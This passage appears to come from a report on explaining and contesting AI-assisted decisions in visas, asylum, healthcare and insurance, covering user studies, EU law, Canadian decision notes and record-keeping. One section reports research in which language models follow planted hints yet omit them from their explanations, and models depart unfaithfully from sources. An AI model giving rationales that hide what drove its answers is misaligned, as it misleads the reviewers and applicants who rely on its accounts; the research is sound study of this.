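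Showing people the evidence itself should therefore help, and often does. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links to sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people whether to accept an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants found the underlying documents more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, so a fluent explanation can partly replace the checking it was meant to support.

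Sources can also mislead people. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again with an AI's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, a much better balance than the doctor in the earlier hospital example achieved.

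The physicians also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Still, a plausible source behind a wrong answer seems especially dangerous, because the physician has checked the source and feels entitled to trust the answer.

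Sometimes a plain recommendation works better than more elaborate advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 228 critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The AI had done better overall than the original doctors on past patient records but was weaker in some kinds of complex case, so the physicians worked on complex cases. The AI gave them a single recommended treatment, a few options to consider, or a few to avoid. A panel of sepsis experts rated the physicians' choices.

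Physicians given a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 42.9% for those told which options to avoid. If the first group had always followed the recommendation, their figure would have been only 31.8%. They often improved on poor advice by moving one step away from it, such as by changing the amount of fluid. One physician wrote that the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". But physicians deciding alone chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time, and no form of advice did significantly better. The result is encouraging about experienced doctors' judgement, but it isn't a good reason to buy that particular AI.

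### Reasons written by language models

A language model can produce an answer and a rationale for it in the same response. Researchers call the rationale faithful if it reflects what actually produced the answer, and plausible if it merely sounds right. A points-based score is faithful by design, because the points are the calculation. A language model's rationale is more generated text, so nothing in the design guarantees that it is faithful.

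The clearest evidence that a model's explanation can leave out what changed its answer comes from experiments in which researchers know what the change was. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, then repeated the questions with a hint naming a wrong option as correct. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without the hint, but chose the hinted option 74% to 85% of the time when it was included. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

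An asylum file could contain a similar hint, such as a previous official's note that the applicant "seems unreliable". A model might rate the applicant's account as unconvincing because of that note, but produce an explanation that lists three small inconsistencies in dates instead. A caseworker who checked the inconsistencies would find all three in the file, but still wouldn't know that the note had affected the result.

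Unfaithful reasoning also takes other forms. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that made a mistake in their written steps but still reached the right answer, so the steps as written could not have produced it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites examples without a planted hint. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning for each answer.

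Another way to test a rationale is to remove something it cites from the question and see whether the answer changes. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* with six models, mostly smaller ones, and 150 medical exam questions. In one question about a newborn, GPT-4o-mini cited five clinical facts or conclusions. Removing the baby's heart defect changed the answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not. Across all the models, removing a cited item changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. When Afolabi and colleagues removed parts of the question that matched individual reasoning steps, the answer changed about 10% of the time.

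These figures probably make the rationales look worse than they are. Suppose a visa file contains a forged bank statement and a forged employer's letter, and either would justify refusal. Removing one leaves the answer unchanged even if the model used both. Such overlap could also help explain why correct answers in Bolla and colleagues' study depended less on the cited items than wrong ones did. Easy questions may contain several clues to the right answer, while a shaky wrong answer may change after almost any edit. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests are unsuitable for models' explanations of themselves, partly because an unrelated change to the wording can affect an answer. The hint experiments are more convincing because the added hint clearly moved the models towards a particular wrong answer.

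Reviewers can still use an unfaithful rationale as a list of things to check. If it cites a two-month gap in the baker's bank statements, the officer can look for the gap and decide whether it matters, even if it didn't affect the model's output. But she can't use the rationale to rule out a hidden influence such as nationality. The office has to test for that by changing the nationality in test files and seeing whether the output changes.

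### What a summary leaves out

A summary needs to be faithful to the document it replaces. A caseworker can question an invented fact because it appears in the summary, but has no sentence to check when the summary leaves something out, such as the police visit on page 31.

Models may also depart from a source because of their safety training. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on sources that clashed with what they had been trained to treat as acceptable or true. In 65% of the written reasoning from a Claude Sonnet model, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then produced an unfaithful output. Someone reading only that reasoning might think it responsible, without realising that the model was supposed to reproduce the source's content. The test was designed to provoke this conflict, so the figure isn't an error rate for ordinary summaries. But an asylum summary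 has to include the applicant's claims even if they sound unlikely, because judging them is the caseworker's job.

### Choosing an explanation and testing it

Since reviewers benefit most from things they can check quickly, a summary or rationale should link each statement to its exact place in the file. Showing the passage beside the statement helps, because people often don't follow links. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues describe, participants opened at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. The office also has to check that the links are right. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study judged that only about 61% of the AI's cited sources supported its answers.

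Links from the summary to the transcript don't reveal omissions, so the office also needs links in the other direction. For example, the screen could shade every part of the transcript that the summary covers. If pages 30 to 33 were unshaded, a caseworker could read them before deciding. She would still have to judge whether a shaded passage was summarised fairly, and the office would have to test whether caseworkers read the unshaded passages.

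The screen should also show what the software didn't consider. For the baker, "employer's letter missing; tax returns not assessed" would be more useful than a long paragraph about financial risk. It would also stop the officer from treating missing information as evidence against the applicant.

The screen should also show the software's known weak spots, especially those that no explanation of an individual flag could reveal. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one of their models to Stanford, the share of fluid-on-the-lungs cases it detected fell from 42% to under 1%. A heat map on each positive finding would have shown radiologists almost nothing of this problem, because the model had stopped making such findings. A note saying "this tool misses nearly all fluid on the lungs at this hospital" would have alerted them to it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings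 also made people less likely to pick up an AI's bias, though in a simulated diagnosis task with fictitious diseases.

Before adopting any explanation, the office should test it on files for which it knows the right answer, including plenty on which the software is wrong. Asking officers whether they trust or like the explanation isn't enough. Nor is overall accuracy. Suppose officers decide correctly on 80% of files when the software is right and 60% when it is wrong, and that an explanation changes these figures to 95% and 40%:

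| Files | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Test files, software right on 80% | 76% | 84% |
| Flagged files in the invented visa office, software right on 47% | 69% | 66% |

Officers now miss more of the software's errors, and the explanation makes decisions on the flagged files worse, even though it looks like a success on the test files. The office should therefore report results separately for cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong, and record how long each review takes.

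A visa office can also test whether officers use the content of an explanation or are just reassured by having one. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the facts in an AI's explanations of insulin doses so that the explanations no longer made sense, then gave them to clinicians without telling them. The office could do the same with closed files. If officers followed the tool just as often with scrambled explanations as with real ones, the explanations would be adding to their confidence without helping them find errors.

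## Giving the affected person reasons and a way to contest

An explanation that helps an officer check a flag may be of little use to the applicant, who has only a letter. The officer has the whole file, knows the rules and can act on what she finds. To challenge a refusal, the applicant needs to learn from the letter what counted against her, and someone has to consider her answer.

### What the person needs, in order

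Suppose the visa office refuses the self-employed baker who wants to visit her sister. She needs:

1. notice that software took part, and what it did
2. the facts the office relied on, and where it got them
3. reasons tied to the legal test she failed
4. a chance to correct the facts and answer the case against her
5. reconsideration by someone who can change the result.

The order matters because each step makes the next one easier. An asylum applicant who doesn't know that software summarised her interview won't ask to see the summary. If the baker doesn't know why the office refused her, she can only guess what to send. The notice also has to be specific, because an applicant learns almost nothing about her own application from "we may use automated tools".

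The best time for her to respond is before the refusal, when one email might settle the matter. Afterwards, she may have to submit a new application and pay another fee to give the same answer. Britain's Article 22C safeguards cover much of this list, but only for solely automated decisions.

The last step has to allow for exceptions as well as mistakes. Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *A cold, technical decision-maker*, held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States on imagined uses of AI, such as diagnosing strokes and scoring credit. Participants thought of AI as applying rigid criteria and feared losing what the paper calls "negotiability", the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around the system. An explanation can't supply this flexibility, since an applicant may understand exactly which rule she failed and still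 need an exception. The workshops were small and took place in 2019, before today's language models, so they are weak evidence of public opinion now.

### When a true account of a score is a bad reason

The office could write to the baker: "Your score was 6. We flag applications that score 5 or more. The missing employer's letter added 3 points." All of this would be true, but the score doesn't establish whether she could pay for her visit and would go home afterward, which is what the officer had to decide. The explanation also gives no reason why a bakery owner, who has no employer to write a letter, would be less likely to go home than a bakery employee.

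Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the "context of discovery", which is how someone reached a result, and the "context of justification", which is what supports it. A lender's software might report that an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards a rejection. That describes how the software reached its result, but not whether the law allows the lender to consider age. Górski argues that a right to explanation should therefore include a legal justification. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Edwards and Veale, similarly argues that even an accurate account of what influenced a score isn't meaningful if the person can't use it to contest, correct or object.

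The argument is stronger for visas than for Górski's own example of credit. A visa officer has to apply legal criteria, so there is always a standard for justifying a refusal, while a private lender has more freedom to choose its customers. But a justification alone can mislead. An officer who refuses mainly because of a red rating can usually find a weakness in a bank statement to cite. The applicant needs the legal reasons so that she can contest them, and an account of how the software influenced the decision so that she can question whether those were the real reasons.

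### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is the EU's leading ruling on what an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

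In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the company had broken the GDPR by not giving CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The ruling became final, but Vienna's city authorities refused to enforce it, even though the company had told her nothing more. She sued again, and the second court appointed an expert, who thought she needed her data, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert thought the company would also have to list other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

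The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show them which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A company can't avoid explaining by arguing that its system is too complicated. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed her result. If the score she received differed from the one behind the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet would also have to explain how it reached the score behind the refusal.

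The court reasoned that people need an explanation because they can't properly use their right to contest an automated decision without understanding the reasons for it.

A company can no longer refuse an explanation just by claiming trade secrecy. If it thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret has not been repealed, but Austrian authorities and courts are no longer allowed to apply it, as the data protection blog datenschutz notizen explains.

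This seems a sensible compromise, but it leaves CK dependent on an authority or court, because only they can check the company's explanation against the real calculation. A short, clear explanation is easier to use than a formula but harder to verify, and the company had already given her information that appeared to be false. Checking can also take years. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and it still left the final decision to the court in Vienna.

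The ruling applies to solely automated decisions, including scores on which someone else relies heavily. It does not help the baker if an officer properly considered her file. The modernised Convention 108, a Council of Europe data protection treaty, is broader. As *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points out, it entitles people to know the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them, even if a person was also involved in the decision.

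### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act could help the baker even if an officer decided her case. It covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

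The article also applies to decisions that are not solely automated, so it fills much of the gap that the GDPR leaves when a competent officer makes a decision with influential software.

Article 86 has considerable limits, though. The provider judges whether its tool qualifies for the exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks, according to Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*. If it decides that the tool qualifies, applicants have no right under Article 86 unless someone successfully challenges that decision. Software that the Act regulates only as a medical device is outside Article 86, so most patients couldn't use the right to ask about a diagnosis. EU or national law can create exceptions. Article 86 also doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Górski thinks this rules it out for consumer credit, and according to an article for the research programme AlgoSoc, it is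 likely to remain secondary to the GDPR.

The person also has to ask for the explanation, so she needs to know that software was involved. Article 26 of the Act will help, since it requires deployers to tell people when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them.

The deployer may not know enough to explain a decision. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) shows how a personnel department relies on its software supplier for information, while the supplier relies on the company that built the language model. If that company discloses little, the rejected candidate gets a vague explanation. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers supply standard explanation cards, which deployers could use when they write to the affected person. This might work, but only if deployers make such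 information a condition of the contract.

It is unclear when the right begins. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives 2 December 2027, when other rules on listed systems start to apply. But White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Under the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, provisions without their own date have applied since 2 August 2026, so on a literal reading the baker could already ask for an explanation. The later date is probably right in practice, because the rule that makes a listed system high-risk is in the postponed chapter. Public authorities may have until August 2030 to make systems they already use comply.

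### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice suggested telling CK how different data would have changed her result, which is a counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this method for automated decisions. In the paper's example, a lender tells a loan applicant that it refused her because she earned £30,000, and that she would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. The lender doesn't have to reveal how its model works. The explanation is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

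Let *x* be the applicant's facts, *f*(*x*) her score, and *d*(*x*, *x*′) the distance between her real facts and a changed set *x*′. If the office flags scores of 5 or more, the ideal counterfactual is the *x*′ with the smallest *d*(*x*, *x*′) for which *f*(*x*′) is below 5.

The baker's score of 6 included 3 points for having no employer's letter, 2 for no previous travel and 2 for a trip costing more than 10% of her income. Say that she earns £24,000 a year and the trip costs £2,900:

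| If this had been different | Her score | Could she do it? |
|---|---|---|
| She had a letter from an employer | 3 | No, she works for herself |
| She had travelled before | 4 | Not soon or cheaply |
| Her trip cost £500 less | 4 | Yes |

All three counterfactuals are true. If *d* counts the number of facts changed, they are also equally close, so the office's choice of measure determines which one she hears about. Wachter and colleagues recognise this and suggest that it will often help to give several counterfactuals and to consider which facts the person can change.

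An office should also include changes the person can't make, because they can reveal grounds for contesting the decision. The baker can't get an employer's letter, but if she is told that one would have removed the flag, she learns that the tool penalises self-employment, which is her best ground for contesting it. Górski gives a similar example, in which a 55-year-old is told that the lender would have approved her loan had she been 50 or younger. She can't act on this, but it could be important evidence of age discrimination.

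People can also use counterfactuals to game the system. The baker could write £2,400 on the form and still spend £2,900, and an applicant whose cousin owns a company could ask him for an employer's letter. A visa agent who collected enough refusal letters could work out much of the scoring. The office can reduce this risk by relying on facts it can verify, such as tax records, which would also improve the tool.

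A more basic problem is that, in a hybrid decision, these counterfactuals predict only the flag. The baker could shorten her trip, avoid the flag and still be refused because the officer doubts her finances. The officer's judgement doesn't follow a formula, so software can't calculate what would have changed it. The officer can only write down what evidence would have satisfied her. Even for the flag, a counterfactual is reliable only if everything else stays the same and the office still uses the same model when the baker reapplies.

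### Canada's decision notes

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada has sent decision notes with most temporary residence refusals since 29 July 2025 and with most permanent residence refusals since 26 May 2026. In these notes, the officer who made the final decision explains the reasons for it. The notes cover visitor visas, study permits and work permits, among others, but not electronic travel authorisations, temporary resident permits or humanitarian and compassionate applications. Leaving out humanitarian applications is unfortunate because decisions on them involve so much discretion.

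Applicants can now see the officer's reasons without going to court, which is a real improvement. But IRCC may remove parts of a note to protect secure, private or other sensitive information. It advises anyone who applies to the Federal Court to state that they have *not* received the reasons for refusal, even if they have the note. The court can then request the complete reasons and check whether IRCC removed anything. An applicant without a lawyer could easily miss this useful advice and think that the honest answer was "received".

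IRCC promises to provide the officer's explanation, but not to describe what software did. An officer could accurately write that the applicant's savings were too low without mentioning that a tool had not approved her eligibility and had sent her file for full review. The officer may not know everything the software did, because IRCC withholds the output of its fraud-pattern tool from deciding officers. IRCC could add a standard line from its case system listing the tools that processed the application and what each one did, without revealing the fraud rules.

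### Telling patients about AI and explaining a denial

A patient whose mammogram was read with the help of software usually has no decision to contest, but knowing about the software lets her ask how accurate it is, whether a radiologist also looked, and perhaps whether someone can read the image again. Patients may also receive messages written by AI. Since January 2025, California has required clinics to disclose when generative AI wrote a message about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a human. The rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first. This exemption is reasonable if professionals read the messages carefully, but patients can't tell whether they did.

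A patient whose insurer won't pay for knee surgery needs to know the specific reason, not just that AI was involved. For example, the insurer could tell her that the policy requires 12 weeks of physiotherapy and that her records show six. If she did the other six weeks at a different clinic, her doctor can then send those records.

American federal rules for employers' health plans already require most of this. A plan that denies a claim must give specific reasons, cite the plan's terms, and describe what further material the patient needs to send and why. If it denies treatment as medically unnecessary, it must explain the clinical judgement or offer to do so free of charge. The person who decides an appeal must be neither the first decision-maker nor her subordinate, and may not simply defer to the first decision.

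These rules are older than today's AI and don't specifically require the plan to disclose that it used AI. Good reasons usually help a patient more than notice of AI does, but they don't replace that notice. If software took the figure of six weeks from a 90-page record and missed the second clinic, the stated reason would still look sound. Knowing that software had extracted the figure would give her doctor a reason to check it.

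### What appeals can't show

The share of appeals that succeed doesn't show how often the original decisions were wrong, because not everyone appeals. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 90 of them win. The error rate for all denials could be anywhere from 0.9%, if the other 9,900 were all correct, to 99.9%, if they were all wrong. The 90% figure in the Lokken lawsuit against UnitedHealth likewise doesn't give the error rate for all denials.

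The answer depends on who appeals. Let *e* be the share of all denials that are wrong. Let *k* be how many times as likely a wrongly denied patient is to appeal as a rightly denied one. If appeals always reach the right result, then:

90/10 = *k* × *e*/(1 − *e*), so *e* = 9/(9 + *k*)

| How many times as likely wrongly denied patients are to appeal (*k*) | Share of all denials that are wrong (*e*) |
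|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 36 | 20% |
| 81 | 10% |

Every row is consistent with the same 90 successful appeals. If the true error rate is 20%, the insurer wrongly denied 2,000 patients, and 1,910 of them never appealed. The value of *k* could even be below 1 if the patients with the strongest cases are too ill to appeal.

A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have sent a test result that was missing before, or the insurer may have given in because fighting the appeal would cost more than the treatment. Appeals can still help the insurer find faults. If 60 of the 90 reversals involved the same physiotherapy rule, the insurer should look at that rule. But to estimate the error rate, it would need independent reviewers to decide a random sample of the other 9,900 again.

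Someone with a good case can have many reasons not to appeal. Deadlines can be short. An applicant normally has 15 days to ask Canada's Federal Court to review an immigration decision made inside the country, and 60 days for one made abroad. If she wins, the court will usually send the case to another officer rather than grant the visa. Hiring a lawyer makes little sense for a two-week holiday, so she is more likely to reapply or give up. Lokken's family paid for nursing care during an appeal, which few families could afford.

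Correcting a wrong decision helps an asylum applicant far less if the government deports her before her appeal. She may lose contact with her lawyer, and winning can't undo what happens to her after she returns. Similarly, American rules for employers' health plans allow up to 72 hours for an urgent appeal, which may be too long for a patient in severe pain. Her doctor might switch to a worse treatment that the plan covers, and the insurer's records would then show another denial that nobody contested.

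Organisations can lower some of these barriers by accepting replies free of charge and starting the deadline only when the person has received full reasons. For the most serious decisions, they can also wait for the appeal before deporting someone or ending her care. Waiting costs money, including in cases the organisation was right to refuse, but this seems worthwhile when a wrong decision can't be reversed.

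### Two letters to the baker

Suppose the officer accepted that the baker would go home, but doubted that she could pay for the trip. A poor refusal letter might read:

> We have refused your application for a visitor visa. An officer made this decision with the help of an automated tool, which scored your application 6 against a threshold of 5. The main factors were your travel history, employment and finances. The officer is not satisfied that you meet the requirements for a visit. You may apply again at any time.

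An adequate one might read:

> We have refused your application to visit your sister in June because you have not shown that you can pay for the trip, as rule 4 of our visitor rules requires. You expect the trip to cost £2,900. Your bank statements show about £350 until 3 March, when you received £2,600. You applied on 11 March. We do not know where this money came from or whether you will have to repay it. Software flagged your application for closer review, mainly because it had no letter from an employer. The officer saw this flag but did not count the missing letter against you, because your tax returns show that you have run a bakery for nine years. She accepts that you would go home after your visit. If any of this is wrong, or you can show where the £2,600 came from, you have until 30 April to reply. A receipt, a loan agreement or a statement from another account would help. There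 is no fee. A different officer, who can grant the visa, will then review your whole application and answer within ten working days. You can ask for a faster answer if you explain why you need one. The enclosed sheet explains how to go to court and where to get free legal advice.

The first letter discloses the software and reports its score accurately. But the baker would probably conclude that she needed an employer's letter or more foreign travel, and her next application could fail because of the same £2,600. The second letter gives her one question to answer and lets her challenge the officer's account of the flag.

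It takes longer to write. At ten extra minutes each, 1,000 refusals would take an officer about 167 more hours, or 22 working days. The office could save some of that time by asking about the £2,600 before refusing. If the money came from the sale of the baker's old oven, a photograph of the receipt might have got her the visa.

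## Recording decisions and assigning responsibility

The better of the two letters tells the baker that the officer saw the software's flag but did not count the missing employer's letter against her. The baker can't check this, and a court or the officer's manager can check it only if the office recorded what happened while the officer was deciding. The office needs the same record to work out who was responsible for a wrong refusal, because that depends on what each person saw and could have done about it.

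### One refusal, reconstructed

Suppose that the baker had already sent the receipt for her old oven. It was a photograph on the last page of her 38-page application, and the office still refused her because it didn't know where the £2,600 came from. A good record of that refusal might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| File | Visitor application received 11 March, 38 pages |
| What the software received | Pages 1–37; page 38, a photograph, failed to load |
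| Versions | Scoring rules 4.2; summary model of 2 February; prompt 17 |
| Officer's first view | 26 March, 10:02–10:11: "Likely grant. Nine years of tax returns. Look at funds." |
| Output as displayed | 10:12: "Score 6, closer review. No employer's letter. Deposit of £2,600, no source found." No warning about page 38 |
| Evidence opened | Form, bank statements and tax returns; never page 38 |
| Officer's final view and reasons | 10:20: "Refuse under rule 4. Source of £2,600 not shown. Missing letter disregarded, self-employed." |
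| Time spent | 18 minutes, nine of them before the output appeared |
| Later corrections | 2 April: applicant points out page 38. 9 April: second officer grants visa. 13 April: office finds 212 other files with unread photographs |

If the office had kept only the refusal and the reasons, an investigator would conclude that a careless officer had overlooked a receipt. The fuller record shows that she was inclined to grant the visa until she read on the screen that there was no source for the money. The software had never received the page that showed the source. She could have opened that page herself, so the record doesn't clear her of blame, but it points to a fault that affected 212 other people.

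The office has to save the output as the officer saw it, because running the software again may not reproduce it. A language model can summarise the same file differently the second time, and the supplier may have retired the old version. The office should save the prompt too, since "list any concerns" and "list the evidence on both sides" could produce very different summaries from the same model.

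The officer's first view is useful only if the screen hides the software's output until she has entered her view. Even then, a change of mind doesn't prove that the software misled her, because it may have pointed out a real problem. The list of opened pages shows which pages she almost certainly didn't read, but it can't confirm which ones she did, because she may have opened some without reading them.

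Corrections should go beside the original entries, never over them. The office can also store a digital fingerprint of each page, a short code calculated from the page's contents. If anyone later alters the page, its new code will not match the stored one.

### Reviewability

The baker's record covers one afternoon's work, but the fault began earlier, when somebody bought or configured software that skipped photographs without warning. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) propose recording the whole process so that others can assess both a single decision and the system behind it. They call this reviewability. The idea comes from English administrative law, in which courts generally examine how an official reached a decision rather than whether it was right.

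Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. In the baker's case, the commissioning records should include what the office asked the supplier to build and how it tested the product before accepting it. The model-building records might show that none of the test files contained a photograph. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "unwitting opacity" for gaps that arise because nobody thought the missing information was worth recording.

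They also insist on recording "what actually occurs", because written procedures are a poor guide to daily practice. An office manual might tell caseworkers to read the whole asylum transcript before the summary, while the logs show that most open the summary first. An auditor who read only the manual would miss this and approve the process.

But recording everything can hide important facts among trivial ones. Cobbe and colleagues therefore say that a useful record should be relevant and comprehensible to the people who will receive the account, accurate (which includes being complete and representative), and proportionate. An engineer investigating the baker's case needs the error message from the failed upload, while the baker needs one sentence telling her that the software did not read page 38.

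Cobbe and colleagues accept that even good records are of little use unless someone has the power to act on them. A reviewable system can also be harsh, because an office can keep careful records of a policy that refuses almost every applicant.

### What the AI Act makes organisations log

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime, though, like the Act's other high-risk rules, it doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, monitor it after sale, and monitor its operation. *Record-Keeping*, a technical guide, suggests logging each output with information about how the system produced it, and giving each dataset a unique identifier.

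The duties concern the software far more than the person using it. Article 12 expressly requires logs to name the people who verified a result only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric features such as faces. The supplier of a visa tool could probably comply with Article 12 without logging the officer's initial opinion, the pages she opened or her reasons. An office that wants to prove its oversight is real will need more than these logs. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that teams often present an organisational chart as evidence, when real evidence includes a named reviewer, her authority to decide, what triggers her intervention and where she can escalate a problem.

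Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out the same minimum for logs that providers control. Six months is too short for many medical cases. Suppose a woman has a clear mammogram and finds a tumour 14 months later. In England she would normally have three years from then to sue. If the hospital had deleted its logs after six months, nobody could find out what score the software gave her.

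### Privacy and surveillance of staff

More detailed records also create risks. An asylum file may name the applicant's relatives and describe her torture, and a log that copies the transcript, the summary and the screen stores these details in several places. Cobbe and colleagues warn that such records could harm people if wrongly disclosed, and could attract the interest of law enforcement or surveillance agencies. The office can reduce the risk by storing a link to the transcript and a digital fingerprint of it instead of another copy, as long as it keeps the original. It should also limit and log access, and delete the records once the deadlines for appeals and claims have passed.

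The record also shows an officer's work minute by minute. A manager could turn the timings into targets, and officers could leave pages open to look thorough. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, but this requirement alone doesn't limit what managers can do with the logs.

The office should keep the timings, because without them nobody could have calculated that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each denial. A sensible compromise is to show managers only team totals, and to open one officer's timings only when an applicant contests a decision or a sample check finds a problem. The office would catch some careless officers later, but honest officers would have less reason to change how they work just to look good in the log.

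### A quotation from nowhere

Records should also show where people's own reasons came from. In *Horvath v. Canada*, decided on 3 November 2026, the Federal Court considered the case of a Hungarian man who had lived in Canada since receiving refugee protection in 2016. The Refugee Protection Division of the Immigration and Refugee Board took that status away in 2024. The government had received a tip that Hungary had charged and convicted him of harassing his ex-partner. He said he hadn't known about this, and that the police force he once worked for had invented the charges in retaliation.

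*Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) describes a case that depended largely on whether harassment counted as a "serious" crime, because someone who committed a serious non-political crime before arriving can't be a refugee. The tribunal included a quotation, attributed to an unnamed Federal Court ruling, that said Canadian courts had consistently held harassment to be a serious crime. Judge Angus Grant found that the quotation appeared nowhere in the court's decisions.

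The tribunal had used an invented quotation to answer the pivotal question. Grant would have excused a forgotten citation to a real ruling, and would not have worried much about an accurate paraphrase. Grant also found other errors in the decision, and sent the case back to the tribunal to decide again.

The man's lawyer, Peter Ivanyi, doesn't believe the tribunal member used a language model, although these models are known to invent quotations. He thinks the tribunal misunderstood the large volume of case law it had received from the government, and that the phantom quotation was probably due to carelessness. AI never came up in the proceedings, and the board says it directs members not to use AI for their decisions.

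That direction is evidence of what members should do, but not of what one member did in 2024. Grant called it "completely unclear" how the quotation came to exist. The member might have misremembered a real case, copied somebody else's mistake or used a chatbot. Two years later, nobody can tell which from the finished decision alone. At the time, the member could easily have noted where each quotation came from. If the member had also had to link each quotation to the original passage, the missing ruling would have been obvious before anyone lost his refugee status, whatever the source of the error.

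Judges make citation errors too. An outside audit found dozens of inaccurate citations in Federal Court decisions, and the court's chief justice said it would review them (Mach, *Organization’s audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations*, 2026). A wrong citation can be a trivial slip, so the audit doesn't show that dozens of rulings were wrong. But an office that checks only text it knows a machine wrote will miss mistakes like the one in *Horvath*.

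A decision can be annulled if the decision-maker is known to have used AI. The Québec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award over the arbitrator's use of AI. Practical Law's *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* (2026) describes the ruling as the first Canadian decision on the subject. According to Saint-Arnaud's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026), Québec's courts have had guidelines since September that let judges use generative AI for some supporting tasks, but not to replace their reasoning, assessment of evidence or deliberation.

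Refused visa applicants may still do better by challenging the reasons for the refusal than by challenging the software. Law360 Canada reports that in Canadian immigration cases, challenges to specific flaws in the decision-maker's reasoning have had more success than broad challenges to automation, which have generally failed. The man in *Horvath* won without having to prove where the quotation came from.

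### Responsibility gaps

A complete record shows what happened, but people can still disagree about who should answer for it. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that sometimes nobody can be held responsible. We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know what it would do and control it. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

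The refusal of the baker's application leaves no such gap, because the supplier could have tested whether its software read photographs, the office could have asked, and the officer could have turned to page 38. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a fraud tool learned to flag everyone whose bank uses a certain typeface, a pattern nobody had intended or thought to look for.

The woman's missed cancer is also a harder case. Suppose her hospital had recently replaced its scanner, and the software gave some tumours low scores on the new images. Because her mammogram scored low, one radiologist read it instead of two, and that radiologist saw nothing. Experts can now find a faint shadow on it. Nobody could have predicted that the software would miss this particular tumour.

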